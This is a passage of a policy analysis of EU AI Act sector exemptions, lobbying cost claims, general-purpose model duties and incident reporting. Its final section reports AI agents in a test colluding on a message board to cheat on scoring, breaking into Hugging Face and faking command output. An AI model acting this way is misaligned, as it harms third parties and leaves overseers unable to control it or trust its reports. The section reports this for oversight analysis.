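The European Parliament and Council explain the machinery exemption only briefly in the recitals. They cite possible overlaps, the need to simplify, and the "specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but don't say what that specific nature is. They do not claim that machinery law was already sufficient, and they ordered new AI requirements on the assumption that it wasn't.

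The Machinery Regulation's track record cannot explain the exemption, because it did not have one. The regulation does not start to apply until 20 January 2027, according to a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, so no manufacturer had yet been legally bound by its rules on self-evolving machines when lawmakers made their decision. The MDR has applied since 2021 and does have a track record, though a patchy one.

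(The briefing also describes a side effect. Most of the 2026 amendments do not apply in Northern Ireland, but the changes to the Machinery Regulation do, because of the post-Brexit arrangements for trade in goods. Writing AI duties into machinery law therefore extends them to a place that the rest of the package does not reach.)

Lobbying clearly played some part. DIGITALEUROPE led a joint letter signed by more than 50 European and national associations, and says that moving machinery to Section B was one of the industry's key proposals. It described the deal as "what happens when legislators listen to industry", though a trade association has an incentive to credit its own lobbying. Lobbying alone does not explain the difference, because DIGITALEUROPE also wanted relief for medical devices and MedTech Europe had supported Parliament's position, and both lost on that point.

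The most likely explanation is that device makers could still seek an exemption through the revision of the MDR and IVDR. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), written after the May deal, that revision would become the main forum for settling the overlap. Negotiators were deadlocked over Annex I in late April, but they could leave devices in Section A without finally refusing device makers, because the Commission's December proposal was still pending. That made it easier for the Council to give way on machinery and for Parliament to give way on devices. The talks were private, so this is an inference from the timing.

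The exemption may also have been easier to draft for machinery. The Machinery Regulation already had a place for safety requirements about machine learning, so lawmakers only had to give the Commission the power to add more. The MDR would have needed its first provisions on AI, and the December bill was the obvious place to debate them.

An exemption for medical devices also had determined opponents, including Health Action International and doctors' groups. Health Action International cites the Standing Committee of European Doctors' feedback on the omnibus, a paper subtitled "Calling for credibility of digital regulations in Europe". In July, after the deal, the German Medical Association set out its conditions for any move. Doctors are harder to dismiss than a testing company because they gain little from extra conformity assessments and have to work with the devices that pass.

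### When a sector could be left without rules

Machinery is the first test of whether the EU can avoid the gap between regimes that Olbrechts had acknowledged as a risk for devices.

Machinery left Section A on 27 July 2026, and its replacement requirements are due two years later. This has not yet deprived anyone of protection, because the AI Act's duties for products would not have started before August 2028 either. The general delay of those duties gave the Commission time to write the replacement requirements before they were needed.

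The Commission needs to adopt the requirements by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another two. Manufacturers will want to see the requirements much earlier, since a machine designed in 2027 may still be on sale in 2030. To give them a year to prepare, the Commission would have to finish by the spring of 2027.

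The amendments do help with one cause of delay, because the Commission doesn't have to wait for a second set of standards. Until AI standards for machinery exist, a manufacturer can follow those written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that its machine meets the new requirements.

But if the requirements themselves are late, machinery does not return to Section A in the meantime. Makers of AI safety systems would have to meet only the general duties and the rules on self-evolving behaviour. The EU's recent record on AI deadlines is poor. The standards are late, and the Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk AI in May 2026, three months after the AI Act's deadline.

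If the Commission introduces its requirements for machinery a year late and gives models already on sale a grace period like the AI Act's, robots launched during that year might never have to meet the requirements.

Lawmakers could have added a simple safeguard by removing machinery from Section A only on the day its new requirements started to apply. The German Medical Association has asked for this condition for medical devices. The industry would still get everything it has publicly asked for, at least if it wants the duties moved rather than removed. MedTech Europe's request for quick action and clear dates is a weaker safeguard, because a legal deadline does little when the Commission misses it.

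### The device reform reopens the question

Medical devices could still leave Section A. The Commission's December 2025 bill went through Parliament's health committee in the autumn of 2026, months after negotiators settled the omnibus.

TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* on 30 September that medical devices might be taken out of the AI Act as part of the MDR reform. The concern was reasonable on procedure as well as substance. A bill about the cost and speed of device certification attracts specialists in devices, and it is easy to overlook a change the bill makes to an annex of another law. However, the health committee knows more about medical devices than the two committees that had handled the omnibus.

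The health committee voted on 3 December 2026. Its text largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, and that the committee had missed a chance to improve safety. Together, these suggest that the committee kept the move of medical devices out of Section A in some form.

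Even if the committee's text keeps the move, the full Parliament must still vote on it. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that this vote would take place in December. Parliament then has to agree on a text with the Council, whose members refused the same move in May. The Council could accept it this time if the bill replaced the Commission's weaker "into account" wording with something like the machinery clause, with a duty to adopt AI requirements by a set date.

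The timing would be tighter for medical devices than for machinery. If the reform took effect in the autumn of 2027 and moved devices to Section B at once, the Commission would have less than a year before August 2028 to write AI requirements for devices from chest-scan software to insulin pumps, while also writing those for machinery. If it took until the start of 2031, the chest-scan firm could sell new models for almost two and a half years without a specific duty to look for gaps in its training data, and its hospital customers would have no duties under the AI Act.

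TÜV-Verband also complains that the reform would mean fewer independent checks. Any software that manufacturers could then assess themselves would lose its high-risk status under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, even if lawmakers leave medical devices in Section A.

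## Why do lawmakers accept the argument?

The car, machinery and medical device industries all argued that AI rules belonged in the laws already governing their products. EU lawmakers left cars outside most of the AI Act, took machinery out on condition that similar duties follow, and kept medical devices in. There are several explanations for why an industry gets an exemption, and each implies that different industries will succeed.

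The simplest explanation is that the industry is right. Two laws can each require the same test, and the second test costs money without protecting anyone. If lawmakers are responding to the merits of the argument, their exemptions should cover the sectors with the most overlap and remove only the duties that overlap.

Another explanation is that officials need information that industry has. Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen*, describes EU lobbying as an exchange in which interest groups trade expertise for influence. The Commission then had fewer staff than the city of Rotterdam, and a member of the European Parliament typically had two advisers, a secretary and an intern to help with every bill. An official who has never seen a conformity assessment may sincerely believe the trade association that explains one. If this explanation is right, industries should do best on technical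 subjects where no other experts speak up.

Some economists are more cynical. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and generally get it written for their own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot have more reason to organise than the many people who each lose a little. This is one form of regulatory capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes as especially likely in AI because the technology changes quickly, firms know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. If capture explains exemptions, the best-organised industries should win them regardless of the merits of their case.

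Firms may also use regulation against their competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in 1983 that a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. A company that has already paid for years of compliance is therefore likely to defend the rules it knows and want them extended to newcomers.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

On its merits, the argument depends heavily on cost. When negotiators agreed to move machinery in May 2026, DIGITALEUROPE said the deal would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". It cited *European AI Standards*, for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe.

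DIGITALEUROPE's director general had used the same number two months earlier in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), which put the initial costs for a firm with 50 workers at between €320,000 and €600,000. A note to the article lists three amounts from the interview study: €300,000 a year for operations, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. They add up to €600,000, which is probably how DIGITALEUROPE got its figure.

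In the study, however, these amounts come from different firms. AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, one medical technology company estimated its certification costs at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. Adding them does not give the cost to any single firm, and it counts staff twice if the legal technology companies had already included staff in their totals.

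Kilian and colleagues don't attribute any of the three amounts to a machinery maker, and the medical technology company belongs to an industry that the May deal left out. The firms also estimated what the AI Act would cost them, without separating out the work they already did under another law. A machinery maker saves only that "duplicative" work, and its share of the amounts is unknown.

Bonefeld-Dahl took the lower figure, €320,000, from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written by outside consultants. They estimated that a firm with 50 employees and no quality management system would spend between €216,000 and €319,000 in its first year. DIGITALEUROPE's minimum is therefore roughly the consultants' highest estimate for a firm without such a system. In its own impact assessment, the Commission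 assumed that companies whose products go through third-party assessment already have one.

### Which assumptions drive the cost

The consultants based these figures largely on interviews with one expert from Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees launching one medical device. They treated about half of most costs as fixed and scaled the rest with the number of staff. Their tables are detailed enough to recalculate the figures. Each row in the table below changes one assumption and keeps the changes from the rows above it.

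| A firm with 50 employees and one AI product | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|
| It has no quality system | €216,000 to €319,000 |
| It has one and needs to upgrade it | €159,000 to €202,000 |
| Its existing staff already maintain the system | €97,000 to €140,000 |
| It needs no new information security system | €50,000 to €93,000 |

The first two rows are the consultants' results. The third subtracts €62,400, the cost of one full-time employee to oversee the quality system. The consultants included this cost for every firm in their tables, although they wrote that firms with an existing quality system do this work anyway. The fourth row subtracts about €47,000 for setting up and auditing an information security system, which the consultants expected to become best practice. This row is somewhat low for many firms, because the consultants said only that the security cost would probably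 be lower if the product processes no personal data.

The top estimate falls by about 70% from the first row to the last. The AI Act is the same in every row, and the only difference is what the firm already has. An established machine maker is probably in the lower half of the table, while a start-up selling its first regulated product is near the top.

Other assumptions probably make the estimates too low. The consultants priced labour at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at their workshop thought too low for AI specialists. The table also leaves out the cost of meeting the AI requirements themselves, which the consultants put at up to about €29,000 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. They also left out the cost of delay, though for a small firm with one product, waiting six months for a certificate could easily cost more than the audits.

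The Commission's headline estimate was €6,000 to €7,000 per system for compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for a notified body's review. DIGITALEUROPE's maximum is more than 40 times as high. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, noted that the Commission had excluded some of the cost categories in the consultants' study. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said it would be "misleading" to count quality systems, because most companies making AI already had them. That is a fair reason to exclude the cost of setting one up, but a firm that has one still needs to upgrade it and pay for an audit, and the headline figures omit those costs.

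The consultants' study also estimates duplication more directly. A firm pays about €23,000 if a notified body assesses the AI in a product separately, and about €16,800 if the notified body does it as part of the product's existing assessment. The €6,200 saving, which the consultants assumed rather than measured, comes from sharing some of the documentation and testing. Someone still has to review the information about the training data. On these figures, only about a quarter of the cost of the AI assessment is duplication. The AI Act already combined the two assessments for products in Section A, so machinery makers could have had this saving without an exemption.

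Inflated figures have persisted in this debate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021) also predicted that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, a think tank that had co-written the consultants' study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the €31 billion figure applied the costs of high-risk AI to all AI and ignored work that firms already did. CEPS was defending its own study, but its first point is easy to check against the text of the Act. DIGITALEUROPE still cited Mueller's 20% figure in its statement on the May 2026 deal.

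Lawmakers also made the argument about cost. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission had underestimated the costs of the AI Act and had ignored small firms that might decide not to invest in AI at all.

That concern is legitimate, and it doesn't depend on the €600,000. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The firm developed an AI camera to tell animals from people, looked at what the AI Act would require, and gave up. The article doesn't name the firm, and one of the burdens it lists, the data protection impact assessment, comes from a different law. Companies will certainly abandon some useful projects this way. But this camera would have controlled whether a machine keeps running when something gets close to it. If it mistook a crouching worker for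 a fox, the worker could lose a hand, so this is the sort of system lawmakers wanted someone to check.

### Do submissions change rules?

Most research on this question is American, because US agencies must invite written comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final one. Researchers can therefore compare the comments with the changes made to the rule. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in 2006 and found that final rules moved towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what other commenters wanted.

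Later findings are mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence, but also large text analyses that found at best weak links between requests and final rules. It describes work by Love on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency had made no related change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies discuss comments, including many they reject, so they can defend the rule in court.

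Klüver used text analysis of European Commission consultations to study 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy initiatives. A group's success depended on how much information was supplied by its whole coalition, meaning all the groups that wanted the same outcome, rather than by the group alone. A later article from this research, *Lobbying as a collective enterprise* (2013), adds the coalition's economic power and its support among citizens as factors. The quality of one association's submission is therefore a poor guide to whether it will get what it wants.

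There is less research on AI. *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a master's thesis on the AI Act's public consultation, found that civil society groups had more success than expected for such a small coalition. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture. Most named agenda-setting as a way industry gains influence, but interviews record what experts believe and can't measure how often it happens.

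Tran and colleagues also examined 2,664 comments on 40 American requests for input on AI. At equal length, comments from civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, which counts against the idea that business wins by overwhelming officials with technical information. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. This is consistent with the fact that trade associations usually make the legal argument that existing rules cover AI. The study counts only citations, so it would miss a firm's account of its own test results, and it doesn't examine whether the agencies changed anything.

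A perfect match between a submission and a law does not prove influence, because officials may have already planned to do what the submission asked. Suppose, with invented figures, that industry groups make 50 requests about a bill and get 30 of them, while patient groups make 30 requests and get 12. Industry looks more influential, with a success rate of 60% against 40%. But if officials had already planned to grant 25 of the industry requests and only 3 of the patient groups' requests, then industry gained 5 of its 50 requests by lobbying, and patient groups gained 9 of their 30. Researchers can count the requests that succeeded, but they rarely know what officials would have done anyway.

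Officials might already agree with an industry for ordinary reasons. Both may have noticed the same problem in a draft. Groups also choose which issues to campaign on, and *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns in the United States, suggests that they may mobilise where they already expect to win.

Written submissions also don't always reveal a group's influence. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2014) examines private conversations between lobbyists and American regulators before an agency proposes a rule. At that stage, a group can shape the draft or keep an issue off the agenda, and the later comments won't show it. Similar conversations might explain why the AI Act's first draft already gave banks deemed compliance, before the European Banking Federation had replied to it.

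Whether anyone opposes the industry seems to matter too. Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 American regulations that the White House budget office reviewed, and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied.

### Who else gains

Like manufacturers, testing companies have something to gain in this dispute. The TÜV firms, for example, earn more if the law requires more outside checks. Kilian, the lead author of the study that produced the €600,000 figure, runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would pay for the tests. It is hard to guess which way these interests would bias the study, so checking its numbers makes more sense.

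AI developers have a reason to like sectoral rules that apply to their customers. The MDR makes the chest-scan firm responsible for the finished device, even if it builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model. The AI Act also puts most duties on the firm that sells the high-risk system, but Kilian and colleagues note that this firm might try to pass some of them back to the model's developer. A developer that wanted to avoid negotiating over those duties could reasonably support its customers' requests for an exemption.

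Regulators may want to protect their remit, as EIOPA may have when it asked lawmakers to leave insurance off the high-risk list. But some regulators have pointed out gaps in their own rules, as the EU's device authorities did in their guidance on AI, and Britain and Germany did at the UN vehicle forum. These statements deserve extra weight because the regulators had little to gain from them.

### Cars, machinery and medical devices

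Lawmakers accepted the argument for cars partly on its merits, because the Commission designed the AI Act to fit a different kind of product law. But if that had been the only reason, they would likely have set a date for adding the AI duties to the type-approval rules, as they later did for machinery.

The argument's merit also explains part of the result for machinery, since TÜV AI.Lab found AI-specific requirements in the Machinery Regulation and in no other Section A law. It does not explain why negotiators reversed the European Commission's choice of sector within about six months, even though neither sectoral law had changed. The Commission had also warned that late standards could significantly raise compliance costs. Because the standards were late for every industry, this is a good reason to delay the duties for everyone, but not to exempt one sector.

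Device makers won no more than car makers, even though MedTech Europe's submissions were detailed and VDA's claims about vehicle software were unsupported. Information explains these outcomes better if one counts what both sides supplied, as Klüver does, and not only what industry supplied. Doctors and Health Action International could tell lawmakers what might go wrong with medical AI without relying on manufacturers, but they had no particular reason to get involved over packing robots.

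The May deal fits poorly with the capture explanation, because DIGITALEUROPE used the same argument and the same cost figures for machinery and medical devices but won only on machinery. The size of the manufacturing industry may not explain the difference. Bonefeld-Dahl counts 2.2 million manufacturing companies in Europe and only 38,000 makers of medical devices, but companies that make lifts, toys and radio equipment are manufacturers too, and their products stayed in Section A. The machinery exemption also requires the Commission to write the AI duties back in by August 2028, a condition that an industry in control of the outcome would probably not have chosen.

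The competition explanation fits the evidence worst. Kilian and colleagues found that companies used to the MDR seemed better prepared for the AI Act than companies from unregulated sectors. They also found that financial technology start-ups feared detailed requirements would favour established institutions. If established firms mainly wanted to burden newcomers, they should have welcomed the Act. Instead, their associations asked for less of it, which would also help their smallest competitors.

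Competition does help explain some of the smaller requests. COCIR, CLEPA and the European Banking Federation, for example, asked for comparable rules on competitors that their own sectoral laws don't cover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new barriers and have more often used existing regulation to their advantage. Established device makers may be in a similar position, since they don't need the AI Act to keep newcomers out if the MDR already does.

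The legislative calendar may have mattered more than any of these explanations in May 2026, because device makers still had their own reform bill pending. That bill will now be a better test. If lawmakers use it to move devices out without setting a date for replacement duties, they will have given device makers an easier exit than machinery makers got, even though device makers have a weaker case on the merits.

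## What do sector exemptions mean for general-purpose AI?

All the exemptions described so far cover a type of product or firm, and a general-purpose AI model is neither. The AI Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is a model that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into many different systems. One such model could mark possible cancers on a chest scan, summarise a loan application and recognise a worker's hand near a robot arm. Its developer may not know about any of these uses.

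Sectoral law is poorly suited to general-purpose AI because it starts from the purpose a maker declares. *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale* (Manis, 2026) describes EU device law as resting exclusively on that declaration. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2012, when a competitor argued that a system for recording electrical activity in the brain needed certification as a medical device and its maker replied that it was not for medical use. The court held that a product for studying the human body is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical purpose. That rule is sensible for laboratory equipment, which shouldn't need clinical evidence, but it works less well for a chatbot that millions of people consult as they would a doctor.

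The AI Act's high-risk rules have a similar weakness. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But a provider has to plan for such misuse only if its system already counts as high-risk, which mostly depends on the intended purpose. Lawmakers therefore gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties that apply whatever a customer does with the model.

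### What model developers have to do

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

1. keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, for national authorities and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models);
2. give information to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
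3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The information that developers give other firms matters most for sector exemptions. It must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to "comply with their obligations pursuant to this Regulation". Developers who release a model openly, with a free licence and public weights, do not have to provide this information or keep the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk.

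The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce any systemic risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

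None of this requires the developer to test how well its model reads chest scans. The voluntary code of practice for the most capable models focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The firm that sells the scan reader is left to check it.

### One model in three products

Suppose three firms build on the same model. The chest-scan firm uses it to mark possible cancers, a bank uses it to assess applicants for loans, and a robot maker uses it to stop an arm when a person comes close. (Assume the robot's safety system keeps learning after sale, so that machinery law requires a third-party assessment and the AI Act counts the system as high-risk.)

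Each firm, not the developer, is the provider of its own high-risk system. The bank would still be the provider if it used an ordinary chatbot on loan applications, because under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm takes on the provider's duties when it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk.

| | Scan reader | Loan assistant | Factory robot |
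|---|---|---|---|
| Without an exemption | All high-risk duties from August 2028 | All high-risk duties from December 2027 | All high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Exemption | None yet, but the device reform could move it to Section B | Deemed compliance for most of the quality-management duty | Moved to Section B in July 2026 |
| Duties after the exemption | Device law alone, until the Commission adds AI requirements | Duties on training data, human oversight and accuracy remain | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
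| Written agreement with the model's developer | Required, unless devices move to Section B | Required | Not required |
| Developer's duties under Article 53 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Moving machinery to Section B left the developer's duties unchanged because of how lawmakers worded the exemption. Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk "AI systems". The developer's duties come from Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, and the Act defines those separately.

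The robot maker, however, loses the written agreement on sharing information that Article 25(4) requires between a high-risk provider and its model supplier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) strengthened this requirement by naming AI models and making breaches punishable by fines, but removed machinery makers from its scope.

The robot maker can still get the standard information under Article 53. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this information exists so that firms can understand the model and meet their own obligations under the AI Act, but the robot maker now has almost none. From August 2028 it should have similar obligations under the Machinery Regulation, and read literally, Article 53 does not require the developer to help with those. A court might read Article 53 more broadly, because the developer has to explain the model's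 limitations anyway. The Commission could also try to add a duty for model suppliers to the new machinery requirements. However, its power is to add health and safety requirements for AI in machinery, and it is unclear whether that covers a company that only supplies a model.

A Section B exemption leaves the model developer's duties intact, but it removes the duties for which a downstream firm would use the developer's information, and the firm's right to ask for more.

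The robot maker would be worst off with an open model that has no systemic risk. Article 53 exempts that model's developer from giving information to other firms. Article 25(4) would normally still require a written agreement to provide information, because its exception for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models, but it no longer applies to machinery. The AI Act would therefore entitle the robot maker only to the public summary of the model's training content. The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds, because a firm can test a model it has downloaded, and it is hard to see how any firm would get a written agreement from unknown developers who posted a model online.

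The robot maker might also train the model further on pictures of factories. Under Commission guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than a robot maker would use. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the guidelines nor the Act make clear who is responsible for a model after a smaller change, so its documentation could go out of date without anyone having to correct it. The high-risk duties help fill this gap for the scan reader, because the firm must document its whole system. Whether they do the same for the robot depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

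Even if device makers stay in Section A, they could lose some of the duties developers owe them, because the Commission's power to limit overlapping duties extends to Article 25. But the MDR requires manufacturers to control their suppliers and puts no matching duty on the suppliers, so it would be hard to call its rules equivalent to Article 25.

### How information gets lost on the way

Even a firm with full rights under Article 25 may not learn much about the AI it uses. A bank might buy its loan assistant's software from one company, which runs it on another company's cloud using a third company's model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) notes that Article 25(4) seems to assume a direct agreement between the high-risk provider and each supplier. The bank may not know who supplies the cloud or the model, in which case it can't sign agreements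 with them.

Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing contracts, from the model's developer to the software company to the bank. This is practical, but each company may leave something out, and Schnurr acknowledges that the article contains little about duties further up the chain. Agents make the problem harder. A system that combines several models and searches the web may connect to a service only while running, and the service's owner may never know that the service contributed to a loan decision.

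Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms of service, unless they market the product for such uses or have knowingly accepted them. This would give model developers an easy way to avoid the high-risk requirements, though it is fair to worry about imposing high-risk paperwork on every web service. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the research series, but the think tank that published it says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

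Article 25(2) already lets providers of finished systems opt out of cooperating with customers who turn those systems into high-risk ones. A chatbot company that clearly prohibits this change owes no cooperation under that paragraph to a bank that makes it anyway. The bank would then have all of a provider's duties without the technical documentation it needs to fulfil them.

Sectoral supervision can also split reports of a single fault among several authorities. In a hypothetical example, an update makes the model worse at noticing small, faint details. Over three months, hospitals report four missed tumours to the device authority, five borrowers complain to the bank's supervisor that the assistant misread a decimal point on a payslip, and factories report two near misses with the robot. If each authority investigates only after six similar reports, none of them will investigate, whereas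 an authority with all 11 reports might suspect the model.

The AI Office is the obvious place to combine incident reports. But under the Act, reports about high-risk systems generally go to national authorities, and reports about machinery will fall under machinery law. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they can only report those they hear about.

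### Chatbots that disclaim a medical or financial purpose

A company can avoid sectoral law altogether by selling a general chatbot and saying that it is not for medical or financial advice. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI also said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health. If one in a thousand of them got a harmful answer, that would be more than 230,000 people a week.

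*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) tested how much language models help people with medical questions. The researchers gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used a language model, while a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group.

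Current models are much stronger than those in the study and may be better at asking for details the user left out. The finding about method still matters, because a model's score when tested alone did not predict how well people did when using it. If the chatbot had been a device, device law would have required a test with representative users.

Soon after ChatGPT Health's launch, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 60 written cases, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In about half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than doctors had judged necessary. A written case gives a chatbot less chance to ask questions than a real conversation does, so the test may overstate the problem. But in emergencies like these, a patient who isn't told to go to hospital immediately could die.

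In August 2025, American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning and psychosis. The doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked. If ChatGPT had been a medical device, its manufacturer would have had to consider whether to report the case. Instead, the public found out because the doctors wrote a journal article.

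The FDA has shown little wish to regulate general chatbots. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said in January 2026 that companies could, without FDA regulation, offer software that simply provides information. American law may be less favourable to these companies than his statement suggests. The exemption for decision-support software covers only tools for health professionals, so it does not apply to a chatbot for patients. Such a chatbot stays outside device law because its developer claims no medical use, but the FDA can infer that a medical use is intended from how the company advertises or sells it. A service that invites people to upload their medical records would be a reasonable test case.

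Finance is similar. In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions. One question gave the annual allowance for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. The Financial Conduct Authority responded that the financial ombudsman and the compensation scheme do not protect people who rely on general-purpose tools. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, had warned in March 2025 that public AI tools are not authorised to give investment advice.

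The warnings are correct, but regulators addressed them to users of the tools, not to the companies offering them. If a bank's app used the same model to give a customer the same recommendation, the bank could be held responsible for it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1985 that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not have to register as an adviser, because it gave everyone the same impersonal advice. That reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot that asks about a user's age and debts.

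EU lawmakers recently wrote a rule that does not depend on a system's declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Official Journal text covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Lawmakers could use the same test for chatbots that foreseeably give medical advice. That rule would be harder to write, because lawmakers would not want to ban health information, and an answer that is good for one patient may be dangerous for another who has one more symptom.

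### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the exercise was scored. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

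No sectoral regulator was clearly responsible for these agents. They weren't medical devices, vehicles or machinery, and OpenAI is not a bank. If they had attacked a hospital or a bank, a sectoral regulator would have become involved, but mainly as the victim's supervisor. EU banks, for example, must report major computer incidents to their own supervisors, but this rule puts no duty on the company whose agents caused the incident. Criminal law is also an awkward fit, because the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this.

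The AI Act might not have applied either. *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, and breaking into another company was not the intended purpose. The main model was internal, but Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement quoted by KQED, OpenAI distinguishes Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model". If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for it under the Act.

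Those duties include reporting serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Unauthorised access to five datasets doesn't clearly qualify. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was written for companies like OpenAI. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, they must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out.

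Even so, Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That leaves some room for argument, as Greenblatt reports that agents faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts, mostly in simple tests, though they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. LawAI, a research group, found it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any of the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

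Sectoral law has an advantage here. The MDR's definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious harm, so a device maker cannot stay silent just because a nurse noticed the fault in time. Regulators of older technologies have had decades to learn that near misses are useful. (A report under SB 53 might not have told the public anything, since Counsel Stack's copy of the statute exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.)

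Without a mandatory report, outsiders depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's account, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt says the agreement limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the intrusion went, which are the first things a regulator would want to know. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

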